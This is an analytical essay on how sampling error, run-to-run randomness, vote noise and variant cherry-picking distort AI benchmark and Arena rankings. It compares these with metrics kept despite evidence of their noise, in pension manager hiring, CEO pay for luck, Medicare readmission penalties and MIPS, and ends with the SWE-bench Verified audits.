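Many leaderboards rank models by their scores on a benchmark. One such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that users reported in open-source software. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. Other leaderboards rank models by human votes. A visitor to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*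 that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

### Sampling error on a fixed test

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its makers could have used, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model tries each of n questions once and gets a share p of them right, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 80 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The gap between two such models has a standard error of 1.8 × √2, or 2.5 points, because chance affects both scores. By the usual standard of about two standard errors, a gap must reach 5 points to count as evidence that one model is better, so models at 82 and 79 percent are statistically tied.

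Many benchmarks are smaller than SWE-bench Verified. The table includes HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which models carry out tasks through the command line. The table assumes one attempt at each task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error at 80% | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 4.2 points | 12 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.1 points | 9 points |
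| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.8 points | 5 points |
| An imaginary large test | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |

These gaps are wider than they need to be, because the calculation treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. Suppose model A solves 405 of 500 problems and model B solves 395. Both solve the same 370 and fail the same 70, so those 440 problems don't help tell the models apart. Of the remaining 60, A alone solves 35 and B alone solves 25. The standard error of the gap is then about √60 / 500, or 1.5 points instead of 2.5. A's 2-point lead is still within the noise, but a lead of just over 3 points would not be.

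Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. On most benchmarks, the gap between two models' scores had about the same standard error as a single model's score. With 500 questions and scores near 80 percent, that is 1.8 points, so a lead of about 3.5 points would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But this comparison requires each model's result on each question, so readers can't make it from leaderboard totals alone.

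### Running the same test again

Some of this error arises because language models pick their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging over several attempts reduces this part of the error but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two typical models that score about 50 percent on HumanEval. For a tester to tell them apart, their scores have to differ by 11 points if the tester compares only their totals, by 8 points if the tester compares them question by question, and by 2 to 4 points if the tester also averages over many attempts.

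Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers run a coding agent (a model plus the software that lets it use tools) only once on each task. They ran six agents on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two randomness settings, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten runs of the same agent at the same setting differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two single runs of one agent will often differ by 2 points, and an improvement of that size reported from one run may be due to chance.

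Detecting a true 2-point improvement with 80 percent probability takes about nine runs of each agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures account only for random variation between runs, since every run used the same 500 problems.

Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation. In theory the model then always picks the most likely next word, but rounding errors and the way computers split up the work still cause small differences, which can grow. On one problem, two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other wrote "Let me check", searched more widely and solved the problem.

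Much of this noise comes from borderline tasks. In one test from *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Some models are also steadier than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents a series of change requests for web applications, ran Anthropic's models three times. Claude Fable 5's score had a standard deviation of 0.004, against about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whose scores in the main results differed by 0.001.

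### Prompts and computers

Scores also depend on how testers write the prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples shifted scores substantially, even though the meaning stayed the same.

The scores of agents that write and run programs also depend on the computer. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, more than the margins between top positions on the leaderboard. According to ZenML, which keeps a database of AI case studies, Anthropic's testing system treated the benchmark's stated resources for each task as a hard limit. Under such a limit, an agent that briefly needs more memory can fail a task it would otherwise have solved.

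Whether such effects are noise or bias depends on the comparison. A lab that always uses the same prompt and computers repeats the same error, which makes it a bias. But the error varies between labs in ways that are hard to predict, so in practice it is noise to someone comparing their scores. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors.

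### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

As models improve, their scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark, and small errors then matter more. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this in 60 text benchmarks. For each, they divided the best model's lead over the fifth-best by the standard error of that lead. With R as the result,

saturation index = exp(−R²)

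An index near 1 means noise could easily account for the whole lead. The study defines high saturation as an index of 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a lead of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level.

This count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. For example, if the best model scores 80 percent on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 75, the usual formula gives a lead of 1.9 standard errors and an index of 0.03, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues instead replace the number of questions with its square root, here about 22, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. This shrinks the same lead to 0.4 standard errors and raises the index to 0.85.

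They tested the effect of this choice by using the actual number of questions instead. Only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks compare in saturation than of how many are saturated. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, partly because of the formula. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them secret.

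### Noise in votes

The Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one AI model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The scale resembles that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 17 points means winning about 52 percent of the votes.

The number of votes limits precision much as the number of questions does. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of √(0.25 / 3,000), or 0.9 percentage points. Near even odds, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points on the Arena's scale, so the score has a standard error of about 6.3 points.

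The voters and their requests also change over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues, whose audit of the Arena is discussed below, found that non-English requests rose from 24 percent of the total in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025. A model that is strong in Russian could have climbed the ranking in that period without getting any better. Careless voting also adds noise. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which replacing 10 percent of the votes with random ones moved models by up to five places.

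Huang and colleagues looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough. In both, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Without these losses, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place. Losing to a weak opponent lowers a model's score more than losing to an equal, so a couple of odd votes can change which model ranks first when the top scores are very close.

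Removing two votes changed the order of two versions of GPT-4 in the Arena, but the researchers picked those votes for their effect. Removing two at random would almost never change the order. Basketball rankings have the same weakness, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team. The Arena result is mainly evidence that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, in which case the Arena had no good reason to rank one above the other.

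The top ranking on MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to the expert judges and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also covers only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

### The best of 27 variants

The noise discussed so far is as likely to lower a model's score as to raise it, unless a developer can collect many scores and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined data on 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants of a model on the Arena at the same time. The Arena published a score only for the variant the developer later released.

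To find out who owned the anonymous variants, the researchers asked the models who had made them. From the answers, they attributed 27 to Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because a model's answer can be wrong. According to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one developer tested 27 variants and then made one public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

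If all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would still differ by luck. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who publishes the best variant's score can expect it to be about two standard errors too high. The table converts this into Arena points for a standard error of 6.3 points, calculated for 3,000 votes, and for one of 11 points, roughly that of an experiment by Singh and colleagues.

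| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | If the standard error is 6.3 points | If it is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors | 14 points | 25 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to the Arena twice, without telling the operators that the two were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The second gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably a real difference in how much voters liked the two variants.

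Arena's operators replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. They are right, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a developer can gain from noise alone by picking the best score.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that these results depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. They also argue that the simulation mixes luck with the benefit of finding a variant that really is better, which they consider a proper use of a leaderboard. Their own simulation used identical variants and gave a gain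 of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

The operators seem to be right that luck alone adds few points to a model's score. Its effect on rank is larger, since four other models fell within the 17 points between the identical copies. The operators add that the gain fades as new votes come in. If the selection used 3,000 votes, the excess in the combined score falls by half after 3,000 new votes and to a tenth after 27,000. However, a developer announcing a new model benefits from its rank in the first few days.

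On fairness, the operators said their policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as the system can handle. They promised that when a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, they would mark scores as provisional until the released model had 2,000 more votes. Willison, writing about their first replies, complained that they had not addressed cherry-picking. Meta never published the scores of its other variants, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its high rank was luck.

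Singh and colleagues also describe advantages that more votes would not remove. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena users. To test how much this data helps, they trained a small model on different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena requests, more Arena data raised the model's win rate against a rival from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and so is not evidence about the Arena itself. If the effect carries over to human voters, it is gaming, and it will last as long as voters keep making similar requests.

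### Experts who reject accepted work

Experts' judgments can be noisy too. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a study of code changes for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes by AI models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 changes by human programmers, without knowing whether a model or a person had written each one. The projects had originally accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them.

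Noise may not explain all of the 32 percent of human changes that the maintainers rejected. Projects can raise their standards over the years, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks. On average they rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points. The 68 percent acceptance rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way because it comes from only 47 changes.

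METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. The models still scored 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback.

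The 24-point gap is a bias in the tests, and it appeared in all three projects. Ranking models by maintainers' verdicts would remove that bias but add noise to each task, because maintainers evidently judge the same code less consistently than the automated tests, which return the same result nearly every time.

### When the order holds

A leaderboard can rank models mostly correctly even when their scores are badly wrong. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs long used to compare image-recognition models, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order largely held. An error that lowers every score by a similar amount has little effect on the ranking. The new test also had 10,000 images,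 enough to keep sampling error below half a point, and the models ranged from quite poor to very good.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found and fixed defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. With 19 agents, that means a typical agent moved by one or two places. A change that small hardly matters when choosing between the top and the bottom of the list, but it could easily change which agent comes first.

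The reliability formula from the first section explains why both can be true. If the true scores of the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the reliability is 10² / (10² + 1.8²), or 0.97. That is well above what psychometricians ask for in decisions about individuals. If the true scores of the five leading models have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the reliability among those five, with the same standard error, is 1² / (1² + 1.8²), or 0.24. RAND described the same problem for physicians within one city.

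In *EvoWeb*, the gaps between tiers of models were 0.05 or more, at least 50 times the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A bonus would probably reward real progress if it were paid for moving a model up a tier, but mostly luck if it were paid for overtaking a rival one point ahead. Luck would then play an even larger part if the team could test 27 variants and report the best.

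## What investors, boards and health payers did after the evidence

Much of the evidence about fund returns and physicians' scores is old enough that it is possible to check what decision makers did afterward. Mark Carhart's study, which found that mutual funds' past returns are a poor guide to future ones, appeared in 1997, and Hofer and colleagues' study of physicians appeared in 1999. Keeping a metric after such a study is published does not by itself count as retention, because the people in charge may never have seen the evidence. It is usually unclear whether pension funds and company boards saw it. In one Medicare case, it is clear that decision makers did, because official advisers presented the evidence to Congress.

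### Pension funds that hire on past returns

Pension funds, university endowments and foundations, which the industry calls plan sponsors, hand much of their money to outside investment managers. A manager with good returns wins more clients and collects more fees, so past returns are an incentive metric even when no one pays a bonus for them.

*The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) followed 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but the excess returns disappeared after the hiring. Sponsors who replaced a manager would have done just as well by keeping the one they fired, based on how the old and new managers performed afterward.

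A sponsor that hired managers on past returns in 1995 could reasonably say it didn't know the evidence against doing so. Sponsors had less excuse from 2002 to 2017, the period covered by *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023). The paper studied 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 US sponsors. For each decision, it listed the other managers who offered the same kind of investment that year, on average 94 for stocks and 72 for bonds, so that the chosen manager could be compared with the alternatives.

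Over the three years before hiring, the chosen managers beat the alternatives by a total of 3.71 percentage points. Over the next three years, they trailed by 0.93 points. Regression to the mean would explain most of the drop. If three-year returns have a reliability of about 0.12, as Fama and French's estimates imply for mutual funds, a lead of 3.71 points should shrink to about 0.4. The chosen managers did worse than that, but only at public pension plans, where they trailed by 1.17 points. Other sponsors saw no detectable difference.

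In the earlier working paper, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) reported that chosen firms did significantly worse than unchosen ones, without limiting this to public plans. That version covered $1.6 trillion of assets and sponsors from 36 countries, while the published version covers $1.1 trillion and only the United States. The finding that private sponsors did no worse than the alternatives is less certain than the finding for public plans, which made about 80 percent of the decisions.

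Defensibility is unlikely to fully explain why sponsors kept choosing managers by their past returns. Goyal and colleagues connect the poor results at public plans to well-documented governance problems, which would fit this explanation because public officials answer to more people. But private sponsors chased past returns too, and personal connections also affected hiring. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised a manager's chance of being hired by about 29 percent, and having a personal connection to the sponsor raised it by about 18 percent. An official would find it harder to defend hiring an acquaintance than hiring a manager with high returns.

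### What sponsors expected of their managers

A sponsor might hire a manager based on past returns because it believes they will continue, or it might doubt that they will but use them because a committee will accept them as a reason. Hiring records look the same in both cases, so Jones and Martinez (2017), in *Institutional Investor Expectations, Manager Performance, and Fund Flows*, tried to tell them apart by finding out what sponsors expected.

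Jones and Martinez used yearly surveys from 1999 to 2011 by Greenwich Associates, a research firm. The sponsors who answered held about half of all institutional investment in US stocks. They rated each of their managers from 1 to 5 on past performance, expected future performance, the quality of decision making and the quality of service. In 2011, they gave an average of 3.81 for past performance and 4.00 for expected performance. Jones and Martinez converted the ratings into rankings and combined them with data on 232 managers' returns and assets. They also had a survey of which managers investment consultants recommended.

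The first result supports the explanation that sponsors held a mistaken belief, because they did expect past performance to continue. A manager at the 75th percentile for past performance ranked about 24 percentiles higher for expected performance than a similar manager at the 25th. But neither past performance nor expected performance predicted a manager's returns over the following year, and all the factors together explained at most 1 percent of the variation in those returns.

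Jones and Martinez then asked where the money went. They measured each manager's flow, the new money that arrived in a year as a share of the assets at the start. If a manager begins with $100 million, earns 10 percent and ends with $140 million, the flow is (140 − 110) / 100, or 30 percent. They estimated, in simplified form,

flow = a + b₁ × expected performance + b₂ × past performance + b₃ × change in consultants' recommendations + other factors

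where each b is the effect of one factor when the others stay the same. Consider two managers whom sponsors expect to do equally well, although one has a much better record. If sponsors care about past returns only as a clue to future ones, they have already taken the better record into account in their expectations, and both managers should attract the same amount of money. In that case b₂ would be about zero and b₁ would be large. If sponsors want a good record for its own sake, b₂ should be large even with expectations held constant.

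The table shows the effects on flow as a share of the manager's assets. For the two kinds of performance, it gives the effect of moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and for consultants, the effect of going from no recommendations to every possible one.

| Factor in the previous year | Using sponsors' ratings of past performance | Using actual past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future performance | −1% (no clear effect) | +10% |
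| Past performance | +31% | +31% |
| Consultants' recommendations | +68% | +57% |

Past performance attracted much more money than sponsors' expectations of future performance did. Consultants' advice also had a large effect, whether or not sponsors expected the recommended managers to do well. Jones and Martinez conclude that sponsors prefer reasons they can defend to their superiors, the people whose money it is and possibly a court. They think it implausible that sponsors would take the trouble to form expectations and then unknowingly fail to act on them.

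Sponsors agreed with each other about managers' future performance about as much as they did about past performance. Jones and Martinez cite this in reply to the objection that the survey may have measured expectations badly, making them seem less important than they are. Expectations from two years earlier had no clear effect on flows either, which is evidence against the objection that sponsors may act slowly because changing managers costs 1 to 2 percent of the money moved.

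A more serious problem is that sponsors rated only managers they already employed, while the flows include money from all of a manager's clients, including new ones. If new clients believed that good returns would continue and gave their money to the managers who had them, past performance would attract money regardless of what existing clients expected, and the regression would give much the same result. The study is good evidence against the idea that existing clients' expectations drive the flows, but it cannot rule out mistaken belief among sponsors hiring a manager for the first time.

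Even so, this evidence supports the defensibility explanation more than the hiring records do. The identity explanation fits less well, because sponsors who were proud of their own judgment would presumably act on it. The coordination explanation is harder to rule out. Jones and Martinez note that sponsors who follow popular measures know they will be "in good company" if they fail, which would also make it risky to abandon those measures alone. There is also some support for the rival view that the metric is still worth having. Sponsors' own expectations predicted nothing, so they lost little by ignoring them, and they had no better measure to use instead.

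### Chief executives paid for luck

An oil company's profits rise when the price of oil does, regardless of what its chief executive does. In principle, the board could estimate how much of the gain came from the oil price and pay a bonus only for the rest. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001) used data from 1984 to 1991 to test whether boards do this. London Business School's *Are CEOs rewarded for luck?* recounts their finding that chief executives' pay rose with oil prices and with the returns of their industry, neither of which a chief executive controls.

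To test whether pay depends on luck, researchers first estimate how much of a company's performance its industry and the wider market can explain, and call that part luck. They then check whether pay rises with it. If a company's shares gain 20 percent in a year when shares in similar companies gain 15 percent, a board that filtered out luck would reward only the remaining 5 percentage points.

In *Executive Pay for Luck*, Choi, Gipper and Shi (2020) compared the decade from 1997 to 2006 with the next one and found less pay for luck in the later decade.

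| Gain due to luck | Extra pay for the chief executive, 1997–2006 | Fall in this effect by 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of profit | $3.46 | 98% |
| 1 percent of return on assets | 1.7 percent | 53% |
| 1 percent of the company's market value | 0.37 percent | 48% |

Boards cut pay for luck by about half or almost entirely, depending on the measure. Choi and colleagues associate the change with new rules, especially one from around 2007 that made companies explain their pay decisions to shareholders in more detail. Pay for luck fell most at companies that gave fuller explanations than the median company. They caution that this does not prove the rule was the cause, because several other reforms came in during the same years. If the rule was the cause, the need for defensible pay decisions can also count against a metric, since a board may find it awkward to admit in public that a bonus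 was for a rise in the oil price.

Researchers also disagree about whether boards treat good and bad luck alike. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn (2006) found that chief executives gained more from good luck than they lost from bad, and many took this as a sign that executives influence their own pay. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, point out that such a test involves at least 17 choices, such as how to define an industry or measure pay. They reproduced the earlier result but found that it did not hold for 2002 to 2014 and disappeared after small changes to the method. Across more than 200 versions of the test, fewer than 3 percent showed a statistically significant bias in the executives' favor, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance at the threshold they used. This is a strong case against the asymmetry, but it does not show that boards ignore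 luck, because a board that raises pay in a boom and cuts it equally in a slump is still paying for luck.

A change in US tax law provided a cleaner test. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. A company that had postponed $350,000 of tax at the old rate now owed only $210,000 and could book the difference as a profit. Other companies had to book losses because tax deductions they had saved up were now worth less. Both effects were one-off results of past business, so a board had no reason to reward or punish anyone for them. Lakshmanan Shivakumar and two colleagues, whose work the London Business School article describes, studied 2,081 companies. Among the companies that gained, chief executives at the quarter with the largest windfalls got an additional raise worth 8.3 percent of their pay, or about $330,000, compared with those at the quarter with the smallest.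 Tax losses did not reduce pay.

These two studies can both be right. When an industry booms, rival companies may try to hire away its executives, so a board that refused to pay for the boom could lose its chief executive. Under this form of the coordination explanation, pay would fall again in a slump. A tax windfall does not make an executive more attractive to rivals, so coordination does not explain those raises. Executives' power over their boards might explain them, since Shivakumar and his colleagues found the effect mainly at companies with weak boards and little attention from analysts or the press.

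Weak boards may not be the whole explanation. In *Relative Performance Evaluation, Pay-for-Luck, and Double-Dipping in CEO Compensation (Digest Summary)*, Danis (2015) summarizes a study in which chief executives were paid for beating their peers or for luck, whichever paid more. This pattern was stronger at companies with good governance.

Yearly figures may also exaggerate how poorly boards tie pay to performance. *Long-Term Pay for Performance*, which added up pay and performance over each chief executive's whole tenure, found a link 2 to 10 times as strong as earlier studies had. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over a long tenure, and boards sometimes correct one year's pay in a later year. The link was still asymmetric, and it was strong among chief executives who outperformed their peers. None of these studies shows whether directors had seen the research on pay for luck, so they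 are better evidence of how boards set pay than of their reasons.

### Medicare's readmission penalties

Medicare has penalized hospitals for high readmission rates since October 2012, under a 2010 law. The penalty can reach 3 percent of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. For each of six conditions and procedures, Medicare compares a hospital's readmissions with the number expected for similar patients. Any excess over Medicare's cutoff counts toward the penalty, even if it is small enough to be due to chance.

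A hospital needs only 25 cases of a condition to receive a score for it. If 20 percent of patients are normally readmitted, the standard error with 25 cases is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25), or 8 percentage points, so an average hospital could easily record 12 or 28 percent. Medicare uses shrinkage, which pulls such a rate most of the way back toward the average. This makes mistaken penalties smaller but does not prevent them, because even a slight excess counts toward a penalty.

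In 2016, Thompson and colleagues published their estimate that about a quarter of the penalty money depended on unreliable rates. Congress changed the scheme that year, but to address a different problem. Hospitals with many poor patients had complained that they were being penalized for their patients' circumstances. Since October 2018, Medicare has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes. This reduces the bias against hospitals with many poor patients, but it doesn't make the rates less noisy. The cutoff for each condition is now the group's median, so about half the hospitals would exceed it even if they were all equally good.

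A rule that Medicare's administrators issued in 2025 changes how noisy the scores are. For penalties from October 2026, it shortens the period of data from three years to two, which makes scores reflect more recent care but adds noise. It also reduces noise by adding patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, which covers about half of all enrollees. If a three-year score had a reliability of 0.40, the rule would raise it to about 0.47 at a hospital where Medicare Advantage doubles the number of patients, because two years of data would then contain a third more cases than three years did before. Reliability would fall to about 0.31 at a hospital with almost no Medicare Advantage patients.

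The penalties are officially meant to encourage hospitals to plan discharges better and coordinate care afterward. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reported in June 2018 that the penalties had helped to reduce readmissions without increasing deaths. That December, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Wadhera and colleagues disputed the claim about deaths. They found that deaths after discharge had risen among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, though they could not establish that the penalties were the cause.

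Neither side's argument depends on whether the scores rank hospitals correctly. The threat of a penalty could improve care everywhere and still punish the wrong hospitals. The record therefore fits the view that the metric is still worth having, provided Wadhera and colleagues are wrong about the deaths. It fits about as well with the view that the metric survives because it is easy to defend, since people readily understand the goal of keeping patients from returning to the hospital. Difficulty coordinating a change explains little here, because Congress can change the rules for every hospital at once.

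### MIPS

The Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) scores individual clinicians or groups of clinicians who treat Medicare patients. The score covers quality, cost, improvements to the practice and use of electronic records, and it determines whether a clinician receives a bonus or a penalty on Medicare fees (MedPAC, 2017). The penalties pay for the bonuses. Congress created MIPS in 2015, in a law that also abolished an unpopular formula for setting physicians' fees. By then, Hofer and colleagues' finding that physicians' scores were unreliable had been public for 16 years.

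Medicare had already tried several schemes of this kind. In an August 2017 letter, MedPAC said that the problems with many of them had been obvious immediately, and that Medicare was building MIPS on much the same measures. MedPAC's analysts were particularly concerned about scores for individual clinicians. According to HealthLeaders, a trade publication, they pointed out that some have few cases, and that nearly everyone already scores close to the maximum on many measures.

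Together, these two problems make a score very noisy. Suppose clinicians give the right treatment to about 95 percent of patients, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If each clinician has 20 patients, the standard deviation from chance is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 20), or 4.9 points. The score's reliability is 2² / (2² + 4.9²), or about 0.14. Even with 100 patients each, it would be only 0.46.

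Clinicians can also game MIPS, because they choose which quality measures to report. According to RevCycleIntelligence, another trade publication, MedPAC warned that clinicians who choose measures they have room to improve on will probably score worse than those who choose measures they already do well on. A clinician with a high score may therefore be skilled, lucky or good at choosing measures.

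In December 2017, Kate Bloniarz of MedPAC's staff told the commissioners, "We need to act on this now" (Frieden, 2017). The first bonuses and penalties were due in 2019, and she warned that an established group of clinicians would form as the payments continued. The commissioners voted 14 to 2 to recommend that Congress end MIPS. MedPAC's *Moving beyond the Merit-based Incentive Payment System* (2018) put the recommendation to Congress in March and proposed a voluntary scheme in which clinicians could form groups and earn a payment for the group's results across its whole patient population. Larger samples would make the scores less noisy, and shared measures would stop clinicians from gaming their scores by choosing which measures to report.

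This is the clearest case so far of an institution keeping a metric despite the evidence. Congress kept MIPS even though its own advisers had given it the evidence, a recommendation and an alternative before any payments went out. HFMA's *Proposal to Eliminate MIPS Appears to Lack Provider Buy-in* (2018), from an association of healthcare finance managers, reported that analysts found it hard to imagine Congress agreeing. Clinicians who disliked MIPS did not necessarily prefer the replacement. Frieden mentions an objection at the December meeting that the replacement could push more physicians into working for hospitals.

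Bond and colleagues (2022) compared the 2019 MIPS scores of about 80,000 primary care physicians with what happened to their patients. Physicians with low scores did worse than those with high scores on three of five measures of routine care, such as screening for breast cancer, but slightly better on the other two. The two groups did not differ consistently on patient outcomes such as emergency visits and hospital stays. Among physicians with low scores, 19 percent were in the best fifth for outcomes, and among those with high scores, 21 percent were in the worst fifth. If the scores had no connection with outcomes, both figures would be 20 percent. These findings undermine the argument that MIPS is worth keeping because it identifies good physicians, although they concern what the scores measure rather than how noisy they are.

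In November 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced its payment rules for 2027. Pennic (2026), in *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule to Accelerate Value-Based Prevention*, reports that the rules will end "traditional MIPS" by 2031, 13 years after MedPAC's recommendation. Physician groups had complained about a fee cut when CMS proposed the rules in July, but Olsen (2026), in *Doctor pay to drop in 2027 under proposed Medicare pay rule*, reports that they welcomed the changes to Medicare's quality payment programs.

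Ending traditional MIPS would leave the rest of MIPS in place. Since 2023, clinicians have also been able to report through MIPS Value Pathways, which are shorter lists of measures for a particular specialty or condition. CMS has promoted the pathways as less work for clinicians and says they make scores easier to compare. They should reduce gaming, because clinicians in the same specialty will choose from the same short list. But individual clinicians' scores will probably stay noisy, because the pathways don't increase the number of patients each clinician sees.

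The most basic official reason for keeping MIPS is that the 2015 law requires it. CMS can change the measures, but only Congress can abolish the scheme, so ordinary legislative inertia may explain much of the delay without any of the five explanations. Bloniarz's warning also suggests a financial motive, since clinicians who receive bonuses would lose them if MIPS ended. Sunk cost is possible too, because practices and CMS had spent heavily on reporting systems, but the record does not show whether they wanted to justify that spending or avoid paying for new systems. Defensibility may have mattered to legislators who wanted to say that Medicare pays for quality. Coordination is a weak explanation, as it was for the readmission penalties, because a single act of Congress would have released every clinician from MIPS on the same day.

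## How AI benchmarks stayed in use after the evidence

Unlike Medicare's administrators, who are legally required to run MIPS, an AI company can drop a benchmark it no longer trusts at its next product launch. The best-documented case in AI is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems described earlier. Its scores are an incentive metric because customers act on them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

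### Two audits in five months

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with problems from 12 open-source projects and tests that models could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained in August 2024 that some problems were hard or impossible to solve as written, which made models look weaker than they were. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers to each, and kept 500.

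On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had built. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faults in the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

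| Fault | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests accept only one way of writing the fix | 49 | The fix must contain a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the problem description |
| The tests cover features that the description leaves out | 26 | The tests cover three bugs, and the description covers one |
| Other | 7 | |

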